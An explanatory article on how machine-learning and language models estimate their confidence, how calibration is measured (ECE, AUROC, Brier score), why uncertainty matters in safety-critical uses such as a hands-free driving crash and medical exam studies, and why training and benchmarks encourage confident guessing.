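# Model confidence and uncertainty as a safety signal in deployed AI systems

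## What is a confidence estimate, and how is it checked?

A confidence estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a machine-learning model's answer is to be correct. A program that sorts skin photographs might output "benign" with a confidence of 0.93. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, might answer a question about a drug dose with a confidence of 0.55. An operator can act on these numbers, for instance by letting the first answer through and sending the second to a pharmacist. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe a wider use in language models, where uncertainty increasingly guides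 what a system does while it runs, such as whether to call a tool or look something up.

Low confidence can have two different causes, which a single confidence number usually combines. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself. If a friend's message reads "see you at the bank at six" and the town has two banks, the reader can't work out which one from general knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. It is like a visitor not knowing when the last bus leaves, which they can find out from the timetable. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that further training or access to documents can reduce epistemic uncertainty, while even a perfect model could not resolve an ambiguous question. The model could, however, ask the user what they meant.

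Liu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from confidence, terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. Uncertainty describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers to a question, while confidence applies to one particular answer. Suppose a model puts 0.95 on "Paris" and 0.05 on "Rome", then picks its answer at random according to those probabilities. Its uncertainty about the question is low, but if it picks "Rome", its confidence in that answer is also low.

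### Ways to get an estimate

The simplest method takes the confidence from a classifier's own output. A neural network classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs "cat", and the highest class probability, 0.67, serves as its confidence. This method needs access to the output probabilities but no extra computation. However, the probabilities must sum to 1 over the model's classes, so a classifier shown a photograph of a teapot still divides the probability among cat, dog and fox, and sometimes assigns nearly all of it to one of them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis on models that can decline to answer,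 lists overconfidence on ambiguous and unrecognizable inputs as the method's known fault.

A language model is a classifier too, with its whole vocabulary as the classes. At each step it assigns a token probability to every word or word piece that could come next. The probability of a complete answer s = (s₁, …, sₙ) to a question x is the product of these:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

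This product is a flawed measure of confidence because it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, though the longer answer may be no less reliable. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has had some empirical success but has little theory behind it. A more serious problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which lowers the probability of each sentence even though both state the same fact.

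One way to avoid the wording problem is to restrict the answer to a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. For open questions, they had the model produce an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of "True", which they call P(True), as the confidence estimate. This worked better when they also showed the model several other answers it had generated to the same question. Both methods require token probabilities, which some providers do not expose, and P(True) adds at least one more pass through the model.

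Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, in words or as a percentage. Getting it requires only text access to the model and a few extra tokens. But a stated "85%" is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probabilities the model gave the answer, so whether it tracks accuracy has to be measured.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples also requires only the model's text output. A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.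 They call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily like this confabulations. When answers are single words or numbers, the share of samples that match an answer can serve as its confidence, so 8 matches in 10 give 0.8. Full sentences rarely match word for word, a problem that semantic entropy addresses.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in three steps. First, sample several answers to the question. Second, group them by meaning: two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model judges whether it does. Third, add up the probabilities within each group c and compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

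SE(x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which is much closer to how little real doubt there is. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and counts how many sampled answers share each meaning, so it works even when a model's provider returns only text. Nine samples that mean Paris and one that means London give the same 0.33. For longer passages, they split the text into separate factual claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure semantic entropy over fresh answers to those questions.

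*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sampling takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as producing a single answer. Grouping the samples by meaning adds relatively little, since the model that compares them can be small, but the grouping can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which some samples dated a television launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The algorithm treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A more serious limit is that the method only catches errors that vary between samples. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample, its semantic entropy will be zero.

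*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy measures exactly the aleatoric part of uncertainty in the usual mathematical split. This split uses "aleatoric" slightly oddly, for any spread within the predictions of one fixed model. A model that has learned little about a topic often gives varied answers too, so the measure can catch some gaps in knowledge. The epistemic part is the disagreement among different models that the same training data could have produced, and no amount of sampling from one model will reveal it.

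Ensembles measure that disagreement directly. The developer trains several models on the same task from different random starting points, averages their probabilities for each answer, and uses the highest average as the confidence. Suppose two models each give "benign" a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, and the models agree that the image is unclear. If one instead gives it 1.0 and the other 0.0, the average is still 0.5, but the models contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the spread between the models' probabilities as well as the average. An ensemble of five needs five training runs and five computations per case, and Kuhn and colleagues say that training one is often prohibitively expensive for large language models. Rabanser describes substitutes that need only one training run. Monte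 Carlo dropout runs one network several times with a different random part of it switched off each time. Another substitute compares versions of the model that the developer saved during training.

The last family, probes, uses the model's internal activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes these numbers as input and predicts whether the answer will be right. Training one this way requires many questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor as part of the language model itself; it estimates, from the question alone, the chance that the model will answer correctly. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe without known answers. They had the model generate ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, labeled each question's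 entropy as high or low, and trained the probe to predict that label from the activations of a single run. In use, the probe needs no repeated sampling, so it adds almost no computation, and it can run before the model produces its first word. It was less accurate than computing semantic entropy from sampled answers.

| Method | Access needed | Cost beyond one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | Output probabilities | None |
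| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None; at least one extra pass for P(True) |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples, including semantic entropy | Text only (token probabilities for the original version) | About 5 to 10 times the computation |
| Ensemble | Control of training | One training run and one computation per member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The model itself | Several computations per case |
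| Probe | Internal activations | Training once; almost nothing per case |

Methods that take little compute do not always perform well. Farquhar and colleagues compared four of these approaches on 30 pairings of a question set with a 2023 language model. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Semantic entropy reached 0.79, while P(True), a probe and the plain entropy of token sequences all scored about 0.69. The probe scored even lower when the researchers tested it on a different kind of question from those it was trained on.

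### Ways to check it

Checking a confidence estimate requires a set of answers marked right or wrong. Marking is trivial for multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers need human graders, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model as judge. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of method can change an experiment's conclusion.

A hypothetical model, A, has answered 100 questions. It gave 50 answers with confidence 0.9, and 40 of those were right. It gave the other 50 with confidence 0.6, and 30 of those were right.

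Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

so that of answers given at 0.9, nine in ten are right. Model A falls short at 0.9, where only eight in ten are. To condense such gaps into one number, researchers sort the n answers into bands B₁, …, B_M by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

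ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a band, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. For model A, the formula gives 0.5 · |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. The result depends on how one draws the bands. Guo and colleagues used 15 bands of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of answers, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. An average can also hide a large gap in one band, so for high-risk uses Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap too, which is 0.1 for model A.

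Suppose a second model, B, gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 times in 100. All its answers fall in one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero, which is better than A's. But B's scores are useless for deciding which answers to double-check, because the 30 wrong answers have the same score as the 70 right ones.

AUROC detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For model A, the right answer scores higher with probability (40/70) · (20/30) ≈ 0.38, and the two tie with probability of about 0.48, so AUROC is about 0.62. For model B, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the level expected from random scores. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it also works for a quantity like semantic entropy, which is not a probability, once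 its sign is flipped so that low entropy counts as a high score.

Because of the same property, AUROC does not measure calibration. A hypothetical model C gives each of its 70 right answers a confidence of 0.2 and each of its 30 wrong answers 0.1. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.59, and an operator who accepted only answers above 0.5 would accept none.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

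Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. Model A scores 0.205 and Model B scores 0.210, so A does slightly better despite its worse ECE. However, a bad combined score does not show which fault caused it.

The remaining two measures describe the confidence in use. An operator sets a threshold τ, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least τ. Otherwise it gives no answer (abstention) or passes the case to a person or another system (deferral). Coverage is the share of cases that the system still answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those:

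coverage(τ) = (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / n

selective risk(τ) = (number of wrong answers with pᵢ ≥ τ) / (number of answers with pᵢ ≥ τ)

With τ at 0.9, model A answers half the questions and its error rate drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Model B can only answer all of the questions or none of them.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Lowest selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 | 0.2, at coverage 0.5 |
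| B: always 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0.3, at coverage 1 |
| C: 0.2 if right, 0.1 if wrong | 0.59 | 0.451 | 1 | 0, at coverage 0.7 |

A safety signal needs good ranking, so that the answers the system holds back are the bad ones, and good calibration, so that the operator can tell in advance how much risk remains in the answers that go through. An operator who sets model A's threshold at 0.9 and takes that number at face value expects 5 errors among the 50 accepted answers but gets 10. If each error is a missed tumour, that difference determines whether the system should be running.

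Calibration is the easier of the two to repair, and the usual tool is temperature scaling. It divides all of a model's logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together: at T = 2, a choice between two options at 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.75 and 0.25. To find T, a developer takes labelled cases that the model did not train on and picks the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall (strictly, the lowest average negative logarithm), a search that takes a fraction of a second. The order of the options within a case never changes, so the model gives the same answers as before and its accuracy stays put. On one image classifier with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. They knew of no earlier use of the idea for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*,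 trace it to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. They also show that the method works from the output probabilities alone when the logits are out of reach, and they flag a trap: if the model happens to get every case in a small calibration set right, the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. (The temperature setting of a chatbot is the same operation, but there a person sets T by hand to make the text more or less varied.)

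Temperature scaling does not help model B because its scores are all identical. More generally, Rabanser shows that recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct errors in that order. Improving the ranking requires a better source of information, such as more samples, more models or a probe. T is also fitted to cases like those in the calibration set and may not suit others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift, when the cases in use differed from those in training and testing.

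## Why does a model's uncertainty matter most in safety-critical cases?

Accuracy and ECE are averages over a set of test cases, and in most sets the routine cases far outnumber the dangerous ones. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, so its accuracy is 99%. Suppose also that 100 of the cases are safety-critical, meaning that an error could injure or kill someone, and that 60 of the errors fall among them. Then the system is right in only 40% of the critical cases, compared with about 99.6% of the other 9,900.

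If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, it is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero, as with model B. But it is 59 percentage points overconfident in the critical cases. It is 0.6 points underconfident in the other cases, which are 99 times as common, so the two gaps cancel. Temperature scaling would change nothing, because a developer who fits T to all the cases together finds no gap to correct. Developers can detect the problem only if they decide which cases are critical and measure accuracy and calibration on those separately.

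### When is it worth acting without review?

The cost of an error determines how much confidence an operator should demand. Let p be the model's confidence in an answer, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of having a person review it. If the system acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) · L. If a person reviews the answer and always catches an error, the cost is R. The system should therefore act alone only when

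(1 − p) · L < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/L

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. If the loss from an error (L) is 1,000 and the loss from a rejection (R) is 10, measured in the same unit, the confidence threshold is 0.99. With R unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.5 if L is 20 and rises to 0.9999 if L is 100,000.

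(Reviewers miss things too. If they catch only a share q of the errors, the condition becomes q · (1 − p) · L < R. With q = 0.5 the threshold in the main example falls from 0.99 to 0.98, because review is now worth less.)

The rule assumes that the model's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 0.99, but answers above it are right only 95% of the time. Each such answer then costs 0.05 · 1,000 = 50 on average, five times the cost of the review that the operator skipped. In general, an answer whose confidence is too high by g costs g · L more than the operator expects. An overestimate of 4 points adds 40 per answer when an error costs 1,000, and less than 1 when it costs 20. The damage from a given overestimate is proportional to L, which is the main reason why the quality of a confidence estimate matters most where the stakes are high.

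The 10,000 cases from the opening example show how much a better confidence score could help. With L at 1,000 and R at 10 for every case, the total loss is 100,000 whether the operator lets everything through, including the 100 errors, or reviews everything. Reviewing only the 100 critical cases stops 60 errors and reduces the total to 41,000, which is 1,000 for the reviews and 40,000 for the remaining 40 errors. But a model that outputs 0.99 throughout gives the operator no way to find those 100 cases, because all 10,000 have the same confidence, exactly at the threshold.

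High stakes also make the threshold harder to check. To be 95% sure that answers above a threshold are wrong less than once in 100, a tester needs to see about 300 of them in a row without an error. For a limit of once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Some methods attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold, but they too depend on suitable test cases, and dangerous cases are usually scarce.

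### Why estimates are weakest on rare cases

Training reduces a model's average error over its training examples, so a type of case that makes up 1% of them has little influence on the trained model. Critical cases are also scarce in testing, since a random sample of 1,000 cases from the opening example would contain only about ten. If the model got four of those ten right, its true accuracy on critical cases could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. To estimate it more precisely, a developer has to collect critical cases deliberately.

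Distribution shift makes this worse, because the rare cases that occur in use may not resemble the rare cases in the test set. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives two examples. A model whose training data ends in 2023 may still produce a plausible answer about the maritime emission standards of 2025. A general-purpose model might treat "my pig is stuck in a pipe" as a question about an animal, when in the oil industry a pig is a device for inspecting pipelines.

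A network can also stay confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Each logit is roughly a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, so an odd input that produces unusually large activations can also produce large logits. Multiplying the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises the top class's probability from 0.67 to 0.99995. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the same logits, whether they are large because of strong evidence or because of a strange input.

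### A crash with two confidence scores

Many dangerous situations are rare because people work to prevent them. For instance, cars seldom stand still in the left lane of a highway at night. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, two cars were stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when a Ford Mustang Mach-E struck the rear one at 72 mph and pushed it into the other. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford was in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode that controls steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

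The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the car's data. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists what the car recorded five times a second in the two seconds before impact. A system that combined camera and radar data rated its confidence in each detection on an internal scale from 0 to 5, which is not a probability. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The system registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0. Confidence stayed at 0 until the collision, and the Ford never braked.

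The NTSB thinks the radar probably detected the stopped car but the camera did not. Radar can mistake a bridge or an overpass for an obstacle, and braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there is dangerous, so manufacturers may delay or withhold braking when only the radar detects something stationary. A false warning does much less harm, and the Ford's collision warning had no confidence threshold. The car requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react.

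The thresholds followed the same logic as the cost rule, because the more harmful action required more confidence. But the rule assumes that a doubtful case can go to a reviewer with only modest expense or delay, as when a doctor looks at an X-ray the next day. In the Ford, low confidence meant that the car continued at 72 mph, the most dangerous thing it could do.

The car needed to recognize the stopped vehicle much earlier, however, so the threshold was not to blame. Full braking from the moment of detection would have lasted only 0.4 seconds and taken less than 9 mph off the car's speed. Nobody had established that the car could detect the obstacle sooner. US government tests of automatic braking for a stopped car went up to 25 mph, and the European programme's went up to about 50. The Ford did well in both. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and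 darkness was probably beyond what the system could handle. Much as in the opening example, the system had good average results on the tested cases but failed on a rare kind of case that had not been tested. A new US standard, with which most new cars must comply by September 2029, requires automatic braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day and at night.

The car also had a camera that monitored the driver. For the last five seconds before impact, the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and had him look straight at a phone. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column, facing the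 driver, and could not see an object between the wheel and the windshield. The system's confidence was high because it measured the direction of her gaze correctly, but it could not detect whether she was looking at a phone.

Neither score was the official cause of the crash. NTSB determined that the driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted because she relied too much on the automation. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and NTSB criticized Ford for letting the hands-free mode run at that speed. Still, the design relied on the driver to catch what the car missed, and on the camera to detect when the driver wasn't watching. Both checks failed at the same time, and the camera's confidence score showed no sign of it.

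### Questions with no right answer

Doctors regularly face cases in which the available information doesn't settle the diagnosis. Most medical benchmarks for language models leave out such cases, because one of the listed answers is always correct. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions whose correct answer had been removed. The researchers took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models had to choose an option and state a confidence. Choosing the new option counted as an abstention, and choosing any other option counted as an error. The researchers called an error unsafe if the stated confidence was above 0.8.

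| Model | Accuracy, correct option present | Mean confidence, correct option present | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Abstentions | Unsafe errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% | 76% |

The table omits the fifth model, LLaMA-3-8B, because its published figures contradict each other: they include more unsafe errors than errors.

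Every model abstained on fewer than 40% of the questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a stated confidence of almost 1 whether or not the correct option was present, so its stated confidence was useless for catching errors made when that option was missing. Its token probabilities were less extreme, averaging 0.66 for the chosen option.

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many unsafe errors, because it was usually less confident when it picked a wrong option. An operator who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.8 would have let through 93 of GPT-5's errors in 500 questions, compared with 214 of GPT-4o's. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence stays "largely insensitive" to the loss of information. That seems too strong for GPT-5, whose mean confidence fell by 12 points. But the drop was far too small to prevent unsafe errors,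 which rose from 3% of GPT-5's answers to 19% when the correct option was removed.

The wording of the abstention option is a weakness in the design. Deleting the right answer from an exam question's list removes no clinical information. For a model that could work out the right answer, every remaining option would be false, including "insufficient information." *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this problem by offering "None of the other answers is correct" when the right answer is gone, and an option about insufficient information only when the context is gone. Some of the failures in the table may therefore reflect a badly worded option, perhaps especially for GPT-5, which could answer the most questions.

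Better wording probably wouldn't remove the problem, though. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos where the correct option was "None of the above". The models gave that option a probability close to zero, wherever it appeared in the list. They were about as confident in the option they chose as they were when the actual answer was listed.

This happens partly because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed options. Suppose a model would give four listed diagnoses probabilities of 0.04, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, and the remaining 0.956 to diagnoses not on the list. Rescaled to the four options, the 0.04 becomes 0.91. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns of this effect in its own results, which include 18 cases whose diagnosis was missing from the options. Adding "None of the above" lets a model assign probability to a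 missing diagnosis, but this helps only if the model uses the option. One model in that study, Jev 1.13, never chose it in the 18 cases, though that is too few to show that it never would. Training that rewards a guess more than a blank may also encourage models to choose a listed diagnosis.

Another experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues is less persuasive. They left the correct option in place and added warnings to the prompt, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-4o's going from 0.91 to 0.90 under the strongest warning. The questions were in fact complete and the models' accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence where it was, but the researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. GPT-5's response was about right, since its confidence stayed within 4 points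 of its accuracy throughout.

These were exam questions with fixed options, and GPT-5, the newest of the five models, dates from August 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems in a clinic. The study is stronger evidence that testing a model only on ordinary questions can miss confident errors. GPT-5 looked slightly underconfident on the ordinary version, which gave no reason to expect that one in every five or six of its answers on the altered version would be a confident error.

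### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 13 requires the provider to state that level in the instructions, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. A provider who knew that accuracy fell to 40% in critical cases would arguably have to disclose it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people interpret the system's output, override it and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. None of the three articles requires a confidence score with each answer.

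These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among the products with the later date.

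The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed the subject for medical devices in draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI, including evidence of how well it performs for different subgroups of patients. Appendices cover user testing and give an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. FDA marks the draft "Not for implementation" and has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, behind its first priorities. The recommendations will not be binding even when final.

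## How well do current language models know when they are wrong?

A confidence threshold helps only if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Early evidence was encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models could partly predict their own correctness. The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A predictor of correctness trained on some tasks also worked to a degree on others, but it was less well calibrated there.

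A year later, OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4 showed that calibration depends on the stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two of the report's charts, both for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that makes highly rated answers more probable.

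### What training does to calibration

Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities because it minimizes a loss equal to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence one word follows 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, while one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. Overconfidence raises the loss, so training tends to remove it.

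Reinforcement learning that scores whole answers does not train a model to match the probability it gives an answer to how often that answer is right. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model's best candidate is right 60% of the time and its second-best 40%. Choosing each candidate at those rates scores 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always choosing the first scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, though it is still right only 60% of the time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct.

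Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared released versions of four families of small open models from two successive stages of training. The first stage trains a model to imitate example answers, and the second trains it to prefer better-rated answers over worse ones. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability the model gave its chosen option, minus its accuracy) was higher after the second stage in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

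Most of this damage was repairable. After Moon applied temperature scaling to both versions, their calibration error differed by at most 1.5 points and their AUROC by at most 0.016. Preference training had made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order much. Moon notes that Kadavath's team saw something similar in 2022, when their models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the team tuned a single temperature. So the GPT-4 result doesn't show that post-training (everything after pretraining) destroys a model's information about its own errors, but it does mean that an operator who takes a finished chatbot's raw probabilities at face value will probably expect too few errors.

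Some fine-tuning may make a model's token probabilities less useful for catching its errors. In *Second Guess*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) fine-tuned two small models on the kinds of questions they were testing. Before fine-tuning, withholding the answers with the most spread-out token probabilities reduced bad outcomes (errors plus right answers withheld) by 4 to 6 points. Afterwards, it reduced them by at most 2.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the models' increased confidence, though fine-tuning could also have shrunk the benefit by leaving fewer errors to catch.

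### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation for hallucination, in which chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. Each part covers one phase of training.

The first part says that pretraining produces errors even when every statement in the training data is true. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if one counts every statement whose probability exceeds a cutoff as "valid". They prove that a model that does badly as a judge must also do badly as a writer:

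error rate in writing ≥ 2 · (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities for its statements are. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. No judge can recognize the right date for someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data, so the model will make errors when it writes about such birthdays.

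For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

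δ concerns the probabilities with which a model produces statements, so the earlier title does not mean that attaching accurate confidence to answers is a fault. A pretrained model has a small δ because it produces guesses about as often as its uncertainty warrants. If it replaced those guesses with "I don't know", its δ would be large, but it could still attach accurate confidence to the answers it gave. Kalai and colleagues also point out that errors are not inevitable in every system, since a database of stored answers plus a calculator would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else.

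The second part of the explanation is that later training doesn't remove the guesses because most tests of language models reward them. These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a blank, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 30 points and gives about 70 wrong answers, while one that abstains scores 0.

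With a penalty of L points per error, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) · L on average. At L = 1, the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the blank is better. In general, guessing beats leaving a blank only when p > L/(1 + L), the same kind of threshold as in Chow's rule.

| Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence | A guess beats a blank above |
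| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint for 3.)

Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a falsehood. Their peer-reviewed follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

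"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, and developers wouldn't lose points for building a cautious model.

One objection, made in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that penalizing wrong answers isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree, and cite school exams that do this. Their new suggestions are to state the penalty in the question and to change the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination.

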